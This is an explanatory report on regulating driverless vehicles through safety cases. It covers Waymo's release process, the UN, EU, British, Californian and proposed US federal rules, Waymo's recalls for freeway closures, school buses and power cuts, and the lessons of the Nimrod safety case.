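The board can approve a release, reject it or restrict it. It can narrow the operational design domain (ODD), for instance by allowing light fog but not dense fog. It can give the release to part of the fleet first and compare those cars' behaviour with the predictions. It can also cap the miles the fleet may drive with the new software, and divide them unevenly among cities. If two cities both have weather within the ODD but one has thicker and less predictable fog, the board can allow fewer miles there.

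A mileage cap limits the damage if the predictions are wrong. Waymo has averaged about 0.7 injury crashes per million miles. Suppose the tests predict the same rate for the fog release but can't rule out a rate of 2. Over the 17 million miles the fleet drives in a month, the higher rate would mean 34 injury crashes, compared with two under a cap of 1 million miles. But a cyclist who meets one of the cars faces the same danger with or without the cap, so a cap can't make up for software that drives worse than a careful human.

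### Judgement inside the company

Waymo does not publish its targets. Favarò and colleagues say industry and regulators first need to agree on what to measure. Even with the targets, an outsider could not work out the board's decision, because the board weighs the twelve results qualitatively and no criterion takes precedence. According to the paper, a single failing indicator seldom makes the risk unreasonable, though single events have blocked releases.

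Favarò and colleagues defend this approach by arguing that nobody can yet combine all the risks of a complex system into one figure. Their argument is reasonable, since there is no obvious way to add the chance of a cyberattack to the chance of a stranded car. But the board can presumably approve a release that has missed a target, and outsiders can't tell whether it did so out of good judgement or impatience. Waymo could publish how often this happens without revealing how its software works.

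Everyone in this process works for Waymo, including the separate team that writes the safety case, so none of them is independent of the company's interest in launching on time.

A certification body such as TÜV SÜD or UL Solutions can supply some of the missing independence. Its assessor reads confidential evidence, interviews staff and compares the safety case with a standard such as UL 4600. Gatik, an American developer of driverless trucks, has published a framework, cited by Favarò and colleagues, for assessing its own safety case.

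Voluntary certification has weaknesses too. The developer chooses and pays the assessor, agrees with it on what to examine, and may be able to keep a bad report private. UL 4600 also sets no acceptable crash rate, so a certificate shows that the safety case covers the right subjects and is coherent, but not that society should accept the risk. If the assessor refuses to issue a certificate, the developer can still put the cars on the road unless a regulator stops it.

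### The United Nations rules

On 24 June 2026 the vehicle forum of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26. It needed two because some countries require type approval before a vehicle goes on sale, while others let the manufacturer declare that its vehicle complies, which is called self-certification. Regulation 185 is for countries that recognise type approvals, and the GTR can also be adapted to self-certification.

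The two texts share their main safety requirements:

- **Safety management:** the manufacturer needs an audited system for managing safety over the driving system's whole life.
- **Safety case:** it must show that the system can safely perform the whole driving task.
- **Tests:** it must combine simulation, track tests and road tests, and show that its simulators are credible.
- **Monitoring:** it must watch how the vehicles perform in service and report the results, and each vehicle must record safety data.

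These requirements come from UN News and from UNECE's *ADS* (2026), which summarises the proposed GTR. The system must be free of unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", a phrase that Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) quotes from the January draft. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the system also may not rely on software that modifies itself as it drives. Developers can presumably still retrain a network and release the result as a new version.

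A conventional vehicle rule can specify a test, such as stopping from a given speed within a given distance. The new rules rely more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, as a Japanese official who helped lead the drafting explained in a session report in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This suits driverless vehicles because a manufacturer could train its software to pass any fixed list of tests. But two authorities could disagree about the same safety case.

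Officials are writing a guidance document to reduce such disagreements, but the UN forum will not vote on it before March 2027. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) reports that some governments wanted it sooner, while others feared that a faster timetable would disrupt their consultations. Regulation 185 may therefore take effect before authorities agree on what counts as enough evidence.

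### Where the UN rules bind

Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members include the European Union, Britain, Japan and Australia. The United Nations (2026) issued its formal notice of the regulation on 30 July. Members have six months to object, so the regulation cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. Even then, it will not apply in countries that have notified their disagreement or opted out.

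Countries that apply the regulation must accept one another's approvals. This saves manufacturers from seeking approval in every market, but it also lets them apply to whichever authority they expect to be easiest. At a drafting session in January, Switzerland asked whether the provisions on authorities' competence would also cover authorities that only receive approvals from abroad, and Britain's representative replied that they would cover only those that grant them. A country could therefore admit vehicles based on a safety case that its own officials lack the expertise to judge.

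GTR 26 falls under a separate 1998 agreement, which the United States, Canada and China have joined, though they have not joined the 1958 one. GTR 26 does not bind manufacturers directly. A country that votes for a GTR must consider adopting it into its own law but may decide not to. Bennett Jones notes that Canada will need domestic regulation before it can enforce the rules. In January, China's representative described national rules that would follow the draft but add more detail, while the American representative said her country would publish the draft for public comment.

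In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, calls the rules the start of "an evolving regulatory framework" and not a definitive validation of the technology. This is fair while the guidance is unfinished and most national decisions are still to come.

### Europe, Britain and California

The European Union acted before the UN, creating a type approval for fully automated vehicles in 2022 through Regulation 2022/1426. It covers services within a set area, trips along fixed routes and automated parking. As adopted, the regulation limited manufacturers to small production runs, with a cap of 1,500 a year for each type of passenger car. An approval authority audits the manufacturer's safety management, studies its safety documents and has the vehicle tested. The authority can appoint a company such as TÜV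 SÜD as its technical service to help, which gives outside assessors more influence than they have under a voluntary contract.

Unlike most of the other rules, the EU regulation suggests a numerical target of one death in 10 million hours of operation. At an average of 25 mph, that is one death in 250 million miles, or 0.4 per 100 million miles, compared with 1.09 on American roads. To show with 95% confidence that a system meets the target, a developer would have to drive about 750 million miles without a death, nearly three times what Waymo's whole fleet had driven by mid-2026. The authority therefore has to judge the argument and the other evidence, even with a target.

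European approval covers the vehicle, but member states decide where it may operate. In Germany, the authorities must approve each operating area, so a company such as MOIA, Volkswagen's robotaxi subsidiary, needs this permission in addition to approval for its vans.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary decides whether to authorise a vehicle, which must be able to drive itself safely and legally. The government must write safety principles meant to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads safer overall. Each authorised vehicle must have a company that is responsible for how it drives. That company commits a crime if it gives the government false or misleading safety information, or withholds information it has to provide. In June 2025 the government said it planned to allow pilot passenger services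 from spring 2026 and to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

California regulates the operation of self-driving vehicles on its roads. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment. A company that charges passengers also needs permission from the Public Utilities Commission. When the DMV opened applications for deployment permits in 2018, it asked companies to describe their testing and certify that they were satisfied their vehicles were safe. Much of the DMV's power comes from its ability to suspend or restrict a permit later, as it has done with Cruise and Waymo.

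A city can also impose limits like those Waymo's Safety Board sets. A bill in Washington, D.C. would allow driverless testing, followed by a limited passenger service by 2028, with a cap of 800 vehicles across all companies, according to FOX 5 DC's *Updated DC bill aims to regulate autonomous vehicles by 2028* (2026). Elected officials would set the cap and could consider traffic and jobs as well as crashes.

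### Self-certification in the United States

Since 1966, American carmakers have certified that their own vehicles meet the safety standards of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA does not approve vehicles before sale, but it can investigate them afterwards and order a recall. The standards cover things like brakes, lights and crash protection, but not whether software can drive, so a company can put its system into an ordinary car that already complies.

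The standards are harder to meet for a vehicle designed without a steering wheel or pedals, because some were written for vehicles with a human driver. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reports that NHTSA has proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for highly automated cars. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the government was also developing requirements for how driverless vehicles behave on the road. These would be a larger change because they would apply to the driving itself.

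### The SELF DRIVE Act

Bob Latta, a Republican from Ohio, introduced the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (H.R. 7390) in the U.S. House on 5 February 2026. The bill would bar manufacturers from selling an automated driving system, or a vehicle equipped with one, without first developing a safety case. The case would have to support the conclusion that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and describe its hardware, software, operational design domain, hazard analyses, test results and acceptance criteria. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration would have until 30 September 2027 to issue a standard requiring a safety case for every version of a system.

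Under the bill, the manufacturer would give NHTSA the safety case "upon request". Companies would not have to submit their cases routinely, and the Center for Auto Safety, an American consumer group, objects to this. Without seeing a case, NHTSA may not know that it has a reason to request it. The bill also requires neither NHTSA's approval of the case before sale nor an outside audit.

The sponsors have publicly argued that a national law is needed. Latta presented the bill as a way to settle open questions about public and passenger safety (Briceno, *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*, 2026). Gus Bilirakis, the Florida Republican who chairs the subcommittee that handled the bill, said that autonomous vehicles could save lives by reducing human error (Bloomberg Government, *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads*, 2026).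 Neither argument is a reason why NHTSA should have to ask for the safety case.

The law could require a full safety case before a company's first driverless service and after major changes, with short summaries of routine updates. This would address a better argument against compulsory submission, which is that NHTSA could not read everything. If ten developers submitted a full case with every monthly release, NHTSA would receive 120 a year, some with thousands of pieces of evidence. Even with fewer full cases, compulsory submission would achieve little unless NHTSA had specialists to read them.

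The bill would also prevent a state from banning the sale of a driving system if the manufacturer had developed the required safety case, even if no one outside the company had read it. States would keep their powers over traffic laws, registration, insurance and congestion. The text does not mention operating permits, so companies and states would probably end up in court over California's. A cap like the one proposed in Washington might survive as a way of managing congestion.

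Other parts of the bill would give outsiders more information. Manufacturers would report serious crashes to a national database and report their driverless mileage every quarter. This could fill the gap that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety complained about. The mileage requirement would expire after five years, and companies could ask to keep some data confidential.

Bilirakis's proposed replacement text, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026), dated 8 February, provides that a safety case "may" describe the manufacturer's safety management, its control of software changes and its monitoring of vehicles in use. The UN rules make safety management and monitoring compulsory. Under Bilirakis's wording, a manufacturer could leave out how it would discover that an assumption in its safety case was no longer true.

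The subcommittee advanced the bill on 10 February by 12 votes to 11, according to Congress Docket. The full Energy and Commerce Committee later approved a broader motor vehicle bill by 48 votes to 1, but it had no major provisions on driverless vehicles. In June the committee's members still had not agreed on the SELF DRIVE Act (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*). That bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

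### Driverless trucks

The BUILD America 250 Act, a $580 billion transport bill, contains separate rules for driverless trucks and buses. The House transport committee approved it 62 to 2 in May 2026. The full House never voted on it, according to Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?* (2026), although the headline of Peters and colleagues' article suggests otherwise.

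Under the bill, the Department of Transportation would have two years to write a national standard. Manufacturers would need a safety case showing that their vehicle is at least as safe as one with a human driver. This could be easier to pass than the UN's careful-driver test, depending on which human drivers the department chose for comparison. The bill would also require a human operator on board when a vehicle carries mainly children or dangerous goods that need warning signs. Remote drivers and driverless-truck dispatchers would have to be in the United States, and time spent monitoring a truck would count towards the legal limit on driving hours.

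Critics say the bill would allow a rapid rollout of untested vehicles, according to Streetsblog USA's *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (2026). The word "untested" is hard to reconcile with a compulsory safety case. A better reason for concern is that the standard could arrive two years after the bill became law, while Aurora's driverless trucks are already running in Texas.

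Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to lead the committee from January, says he will not start the bill from scratch. Land Line is less sure that the next Congress will keep it, and expects lawmakers to extend the existing transport law while they negotiate.

### Who can reject a safety case?

The table compares these arrangements. Where the law does not use the term "safety case", the term here means the safety evidence that the company provides.

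| Arrangement | Who writes it | Who sees it | Who checks it | Who can reject it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's own process | Waymo's safety case team | Waymo staff | Internal reviewers | The Safety Board can refuse a release |
| Voluntary certification | Developer | Assessor, in confidence | Assessor | The assessor can refuse a certificate but can't stop the vehicles |
| UN Regulation 185, once in force | Manufacturer | Approval authority | The authority and its technical service | The authority, before sale |
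| GTR 26 | Manufacturer | Depends on national law | Depends on national law | Depends on national law |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Manufacturer | Approval authority | The authority and its technical service | The authority, before sale |
| Britain's 2024 Act, once fully in force | Company seeking authorisation | Government | Government | The transport secretary, before use |
| California permits | Company seeking a permit | State agencies | State agencies | Either agency can refuse or suspend its own permit |
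| US federal law today | No case required | NHTSA can demand records | NHTSA, if it investigates | Nobody before sale; NHTSA can order a recall |
| SELF DRIVE Act (bill) | Manufacturer | NHTSA, on request | NHTSA, if it asks | Nobody before sale; NHTSA could act afterwards |
| BUILD America 250, trucks and buses (bill) | Manufacturer | Federal rules would decide | Federal rules would decide | Federal rules would decide |

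## What happens when an approved system fails in use?

An approval depends on claims about how a vehicle will behave, and some turn out to be wrong once it is in service. Someone then has to notice the error, impose restrictions to limit the danger, and decide what evidence would justify lifting them. Waymo has had to do this repeatedly since September 2025.

| Failure | Claim that was wrong | What revealed it | Response | Evidence that would justify full use |
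|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed freeway lanes, spring 2026 | The cars stay out of closed lanes | Cars drove into construction zones | Waymo restricted freeway driving within a day | Few entries at closures the engineers have never seen |
| Closed freeway lanes, autumn 2026 | The June fix works | More cars did the same | California banned freeway driving after about six weeks | The same, plus an explanation of why the fix failed |
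| School buses | The cars wait until the bus retracts its stop arm | Waymo's monitoring, then news reports | New software in every car after eight weeks | Illegal passes per bus encountered, before and after the fix |
| Police hand signals | The cars obey an officer until told to go | A crash | New software in every car after six months | Tests in which traffic hides the officer |
| Power cut | Remote staff can answer the cars in time | Stationary cars blocked junctions | Waymo shut down the service | A drill in which most of the fleet asks for help at once |
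| Flooded roads | The cars stop before deep water | A car drove into a flood | Tighter weather limits, before a permanent fix | Tests of stopping for water at higher speeds |

### A year on the freeways

Waymo began driverless freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix on 12 November 2025, at first for only some riders. Its engineers expected new hazards. Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that Pierre Kreitmann, a software engineering director, said freeway collisions are more severe and that construction and police activity can differ there. Construction and police activity both later caused trouble.

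Waymo's recall notice to the federal regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), describes six incidents in April 2026 in which the company's cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Five happened on one day. The company's Field Safety Committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving until staff had improved how the cars handled closures. On 18 May seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on 8 June the Safety Board decided to recall all 3,871 cars capable of driverless freeway trips.

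Waymo said the software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, and that both could happen together. Training the network on more pictures of cones might correct the first problem but would not correct the second. The June update addressed both and made the car slow down when it detected a possible construction zone. Waymo also improved its tracking of planned closures and let remote staff give more help.

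Waymo told NHTSA that it began returning to freeways on 25 June, nine days after the first cars received the update, but Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) dates the return to late July, starting in Phoenix. In August the California Public Utilities Commission approved Waymo's passenger safety plan for a larger service area and a new vehicle (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026), but that approval did not establish that the freeway fix worked.

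The cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. On Interstate 280, a car also tried to pass police vehicles holding back traffic while debris was cleared, and officers had to block its path.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) imposed its freeway ban on 11 November, covering both driverless testing and passenger service. It called the driving an "imminent hazard" because Waymo's cars kept entering zones where people were working, even after the company's earlier corrections. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets too. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company filed two recalls on 19 November, one for closed lanes and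 one for hand signals, each covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. Waymo was still working on the closed-lane remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. At the start of December 2026, its driverless service was therefore limited to surface streets, with no date for a return to freeways.

### When a fix fails

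The simplest explanation for the autumn incidents is that the June software was not good enough. But Waymo had also made corrections in April, before the May incidents, so how it decides that a problem is solved deserves as much scrutiny as the code. Aurora's safety case includes a claim that the company resolves the safety problems it finds. Waymo's repeated entries into closed lanes would count against such a claim even if each had a different technical cause.

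Waymo also reacted more slowly in the autumn. It had restricted freeway driving within a day of the April and May clusters, but it announced the nationwide pause only after California's order, about six weeks after the new incidents began. The new incidents may have looked minor because nobody was hurt. A fault that returns after a fix should still trigger a faster response than a new fault, because it contradicts the claim that justified resuming service.

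The cars also tend to make the same mistake. Three of them entered a single closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. A human driver who misreads a row of cones doesn't make the next driver more likely to misread it, but every Waymo on that road may be running the same software. The operator therefore has to close that stretch of road to the rest of the fleet as soon as the first car makes a mistake.

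### The school-bus fix

Waymo's trouble with school buses began with a software version dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The new version sometimes treated a Waymo car waiting for a stopped school bus as being in the way, and the car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing. Testing the new predictions separately from the older features could easily have missed this.

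Waymo's monitoring detected one of its cars illegally passing a school bus on 22 September, and in October its engineers investigated a rise in such events. They installed a correction in every car between 5 and 17 November. By then, news reports had prompted NHTSA to open an investigation. Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall in December after reviewing, among other things, how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. That comparison helps to estimate the danger, but it is a low standard for behaviour that a careful driver would avoid.

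The violations continued, and the National Transportation Safety Board is investigating an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026, along with similar ones there. According to *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, a summary by the news aggregator Head Topics, a car in a January incident stopped behind a school bus and then drove on because a remote worker had wrongly confirmed that no children were present. If that is right, correcting the driving software would not have been enough, because the car was relying on a person's mistaken answer.

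On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether a recall's remedy had worked. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that a query is not a finding and that the total number of incidents is hidden in the public document.

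Without the total and the dates, outsiders can't tell whether the fix reduced the problem. The faulty version was in wide use for about two months, whereas the cars had been running later versions for almost a year when NHTSA opened its query. Suppose there were 40 incidents in those two months and 60 in the next eight months of school. Most would have happened after the fix, even though the fix had cut the monthly number from 20 to 7.5.

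Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since police don't see every violation and schools close for the summer. The most useful figure would be the number of illegal passes per thousand stopped school buses the cars encounter.

### The power cut

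In the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, the weak point was the staff's capacity to respond to requests from Waymo's cars. Head Topics reports that Waymo had to retrieve at least 63 vehicles manually and that one emergency vehicle was stuck for 40 minutes.

A made-up example shows how such a service can fail suddenly. If 800 cars each request help once an hour, about 13 requests arrive every minute. Forty remote workers who need a minute for each request can handle 40 a minute, so a drill at twice the normal load would go smoothly. But if a power cut makes every car request help once every five minutes, 160 requests arrive each minute, and the queue at first grows by 120 a minute. Cars waiting in the road then block others, which may need help too.

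More staff would help, and so would cars that need less confirmation or can move out of the way while they wait for it. Before the end of the month, the DMV announced plans for rules on how quickly and responsibly remote staff must act. Its 2026 rules also let local officials keep driverless cars out of an area during an emergency, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026).

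### How companies and regulators notice failures

A crash rate would have given poor warning of most of these problems, because Waymo's overall record remained much better than human drivers'. The safety performance indicators in UL 4600 are more useful because each one measures whether a particular claim still holds. For Waymo, they could include entries into closed lanes per thousand closures passed and the longest time a stranded car waits for an answer. The company should decide in advance what figure will trigger a restriction. A single recurrence may be enough for a fault it believes it has corrected.

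Regulators also need reports from outside the company. A mandatory crash report led NHTSA to investigate a Waymo that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. Driving past a school bus without hitting anyone doesn't produce a crash report, which helps explain why the school-bus investigation began with news coverage. Since July 2026, Californian police have been able to send companies "notices of noncompliance" when their cars break traffic laws, according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*. These notices could reveal violations that cause no crash, but only when an officer sees them.

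### Recalls and restrictions

A robotaxi recall usually means a software update, and the filing may not change how the cars drive. Waymo filed the school-bus recall 23 days after it had finished updating the fleet, but filed November's closed-lane recall before it had a remedy. In the second case, the freeway pause protects road workers, rather than the filing. A recall filing does create a public record that NHTSA can use to check the company's account of a fix.

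The hand-signal recall followed a crash on 8 May 2026. A Waymo stopped at a police officer's signal, but passing traffic then hid the officer, and the car moved forward and collided with another vehicle. Waymo began installing a correction in mid-September and finished on 6 November. AutoSpies attributes the delay in making the recall public partly to discussions between NHTSA and Waymo about how robotaxis should respond to people directing traffic.

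Narrowing the operational design domain (ODD) can be quicker than correcting the software. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's cars could slow for deep water on faster roads but fail to stop. By 20 April the company had tightened its weather limits and changed its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy. These measures did not prevent the May pause in Georgia and Texas. A weather limit protects people only if the company recognises dangerous conditions early enough to keep the cars away.

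### Why restrict only freeways?

California's freeway ban left Waymo with a large business. The company still provided more than half a million trips a week, which would bring in over $10 million a week at an assumed fare of $20. Its cars also kept gathering experience on surface streets. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that only five of the company's 15 metropolitan areas had freeway service. Passengers in those five areas may face longer routes and higher fares, but they can still use the service.

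Cruise's suspension, by contrast, covered its whole driverless service in California. A sponsor has much less reason to keep paying during a total ban, because the costs continue without the income. Targeted restrictions also make it easier for a regulator to act early, because an official who can only close the whole service may hesitate over a fault that has injured nobody. The rules the DMV adopted in April 2026 allow it to restrict particular operations.

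A freeway ban is suitable only if the danger is much smaller elsewhere. City streets have construction zones too, but a car at 65 mph has nearly seven times the kinetic energy of the same car at 25 mph. This supports keeping the service open on city streets, provided Waymo monitors closures there as well. Cruise's car could have driven on with a person underneath it on any street, so banning one type of road would not have contained that danger. A restriction aimed at the school-bus fault would have to cover the buses' routes and hours.

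### Returning to the freeways

The DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations, but its public statements set no numerical target. It might, for example, allow one entry into a closed lane per 10,000 closures passed. Under the statistical rule used for the shuttle's recordings, Waymo would then need about 30,000 independent passes without an entry to show with 95% confidence that it met the limit. That would take about a month if its test cars passed 1,000 closures a night with a specialist at the wheel.

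Repeatedly passing the same cones would prove much less than passing unfamiliar layouts. An independent team should therefore choose some of the layouts and keep them from the engineers. These should include missing signs, displaced cones and police cars blocking a lane. Waymo should also explain why its tests before the June return did not reveal the remaining fault. Without that explanation, new tests could miss a fault for the same reason. Even with it, Waymo could sensibly reopen one market first and suspend service there again after a single entry into a closed area.

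### Tesla's Cybercab

NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab robotaxi one day after it launched in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). An audit of Tesla's self-certification concerns whether the car should have entered service as built, while the Waymo investigations concern how cars behaved in use.

The investigation doesn't establish that Tesla's certification was wrong, but its timing makes any error more expensive to correct. Before launch, Tesla could have changed the design or waited. Once the cars are carrying passengers, a finding that they break a federal standard could require a recall. Even a successful audit wouldn't show how well the software drives, which is the main question about a robotaxi, because current American standards don't cover it.

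## How do safety cases go wrong, and how can a reviewer tell?

Waymo discovered only once its cars were in service that some of its claims were wrong. A careful reader can sometimes find such errors before anyone signs the safety case. The best-documented example is the British Ministry of Defence (MOD) safety case for its fleet of Nimrod military aircraft. The finished safety case did not deal with the danger that destroyed RAF Nimrod XV230, which caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people on board.

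### The Nimrod safety case

Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated the loss for the government and concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling, collected in a bay low in the fuselage and caught fire on a duct carrying hot air from the engines. Britain's military aviation regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, says in its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* that it is at least as likely as not that no part of the aircraft failed. The fault was in the design. Engineers had added the duct in about 1969 and permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

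Three organisations produced the Nimrod safety case, according to the Review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and the MOD's Nimrod project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* reports that the work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000.

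BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, a fire caused by the hot duct, was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, the company implied that it had finished the job and deliberately withheld the number of hazards still open. The project team did not read the reports carefully and later rated H73 "Tolerable". QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of the reports. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalls that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

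Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was real evidence, but much of it came from younger aircraft in less demanding use. The RAF had been flying the Nimrods harder since the late 1990s and had repeatedly postponed their retirement. The assumption also made the safety case seem like paperwork, so nobody had much reason to check statements such as these, which the Military Aviation Authority lists:

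| What the safety case stated | What was true |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the bay | The bay had neither |
| The hot duct was in use only during engine start | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the duct's surface cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps and was in poor condition in places |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | The fleet had 30 such leaks a year in 1988, and about one a fortnight by 2006 |

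If the last figure was a rate per aircraft, the fleet would have had to fly 30 million hours a year to produce 30 leaks. A mechanic would have known the figure was wrong, and a crew member would have known the duct stayed hot in flight. But nobody at RAF Kinloss, where the fleet was based, had helped write the safety case, and few people there knew it existed.

The MOD was under financial pressure at the time. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, a chapter of the Review, describes a goal of cutting the defence logistics organisation's costs by 20% over about five years. That pressure may help explain why the project team gave the job to a relatively junior person with little supervision, though it doesn't explain why QinetiQ approved reports it had not read.

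Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he still calls invaluable. But he wanted the MOD to write short ones in-house, with help from operators and maintainers, and to rename them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety. In *Nimrod Review*, a public statement, Haddon-Cave (2009) welcomed the MOD's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations. The regulator still calls them safety cases in its manual, however, and admits there that too many have been collections of evidence with no clear argument linking it to the claim.

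### Does arguing for safety invite bias?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is the best-known critic of the method. Her papers on it include *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016). She objects that people who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that her criticisms echo Haddon-Cave's, and the Nimrod is a good example of what she fears. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes the result as a "paperwork culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments for safety and spend little time making the system safe.

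The objection also applies to regulators. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), an exchange on a safety engineers' mailing list, Andrew Rae summarised Leveson's concern that regulators adopt the applicant's way of thinking when they should challenge it. Peter Ladkin asked why, if so, the engineers who check civil aircraft designs for the American regulator don't suffer badly from the same bias. Another message on the list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, adds that some companies present the same case for the same equipment under both systems, and that assessors treat it in the same way. These are experienced people's impressions, but an assessor who shares the applicant's assumptions would not notice the bias. At most, they show that safety cases are no worse than other kinds of certification.

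Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who defend safety cases, reject some of the criticism because it assumes that developers write them only at the end of a project, but they accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that it may be impossible to produce a safety case without this bias. Developers may therefore only be able to reduce it, and supporters of safety cases have proposed three main ways to do so.

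One way to find errors in a safety case is to search for defeaters, which are reasons its claims might be false. A team trying to prove that fuel could reach the Nimrod's hot duct would have looked at the leak records and found plenty of evidence. But as with the shuttle, a developer short of money may not look very hard.

Another remedy is to separate the reviewers from the authors. The Nimrod safety case had a separate reviewer, QinetiQ, but this did no good because QinetiQ didn't read the reports. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher whose work Haddon-Cave recommends, warns that organisations often have people who can write a safety case but nobody with the skill to criticise it.

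The third remedy is to require every important claim to come with the best evidence against it and a list of the records the team searched. This seems the most useful of the three because a reviewer can check it. If the team writes "none found" and its list leaves out the maintenance records, the reviewer knows to look there next.

### Do safety cases reduce accidents?

Habli and colleagues point out that hardly anyone has established whether safety activities of any kind are effective or worth their cost. The evidence on whether safety cases prevent accidents is therefore weak either way. The Nimrod disaster shows that a bad safety case can reassure people who ought to be worried, but one disaster can't show what safety cases do on average.

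Major accidents are too rare to show quickly whether safety cases prevent them. By the rule used for driverless miles, an industry that had one disaster every 20 years before introducing safety cases would need about 60 years without a disaster to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen. Equipment, training and inspection would also change in that time, so nobody could be sure that safety cases were responsible. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists another published criticism, that the method relies on the regulatory culture around it. Good results in Britain might therefore not carry over to a country where the regulator rarely asks to see the case.

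Researchers could more easily study what happens before an accident. They could count how often work on a safety case leads a developer to change the design, as when the shuttle's developer moved a sensor. If work on a safety case never changes anything, it is unlikely to prevent accidents.

### Fallacies in real arguments

In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Holloway and Knight examined three industrial safety cases for faulty reasoning. They judged its frequency significant and found the same kinds of mistake recurring. They organised these mistakes into a taxonomy for authors and reviewers, which they demonstrated on the same three cases. Three cases are too few to show how common fallacies are elsewhere. A fallacy means that the argument gives no good reason to believe its claim, though the system may still be safe.

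Omitting key evidence is a common fallacy. The Nimrod safety case gave a rate of one leak in a million hours but left out the leaks that mechanics were repairing. A developer risks the same fallacy when it argues that its system is safe because its staff followed a standard. *Preventing Omission of Key Evidence Fallacy in Process-based Argumentations* (Ul Muram, Gallina and Gómez Rodríguez) explains that such an argument can't ensure that the evidence is sufficient. Staff may have carried out every test the standard requires and still have no results for the shuttle's cameras in low sun.

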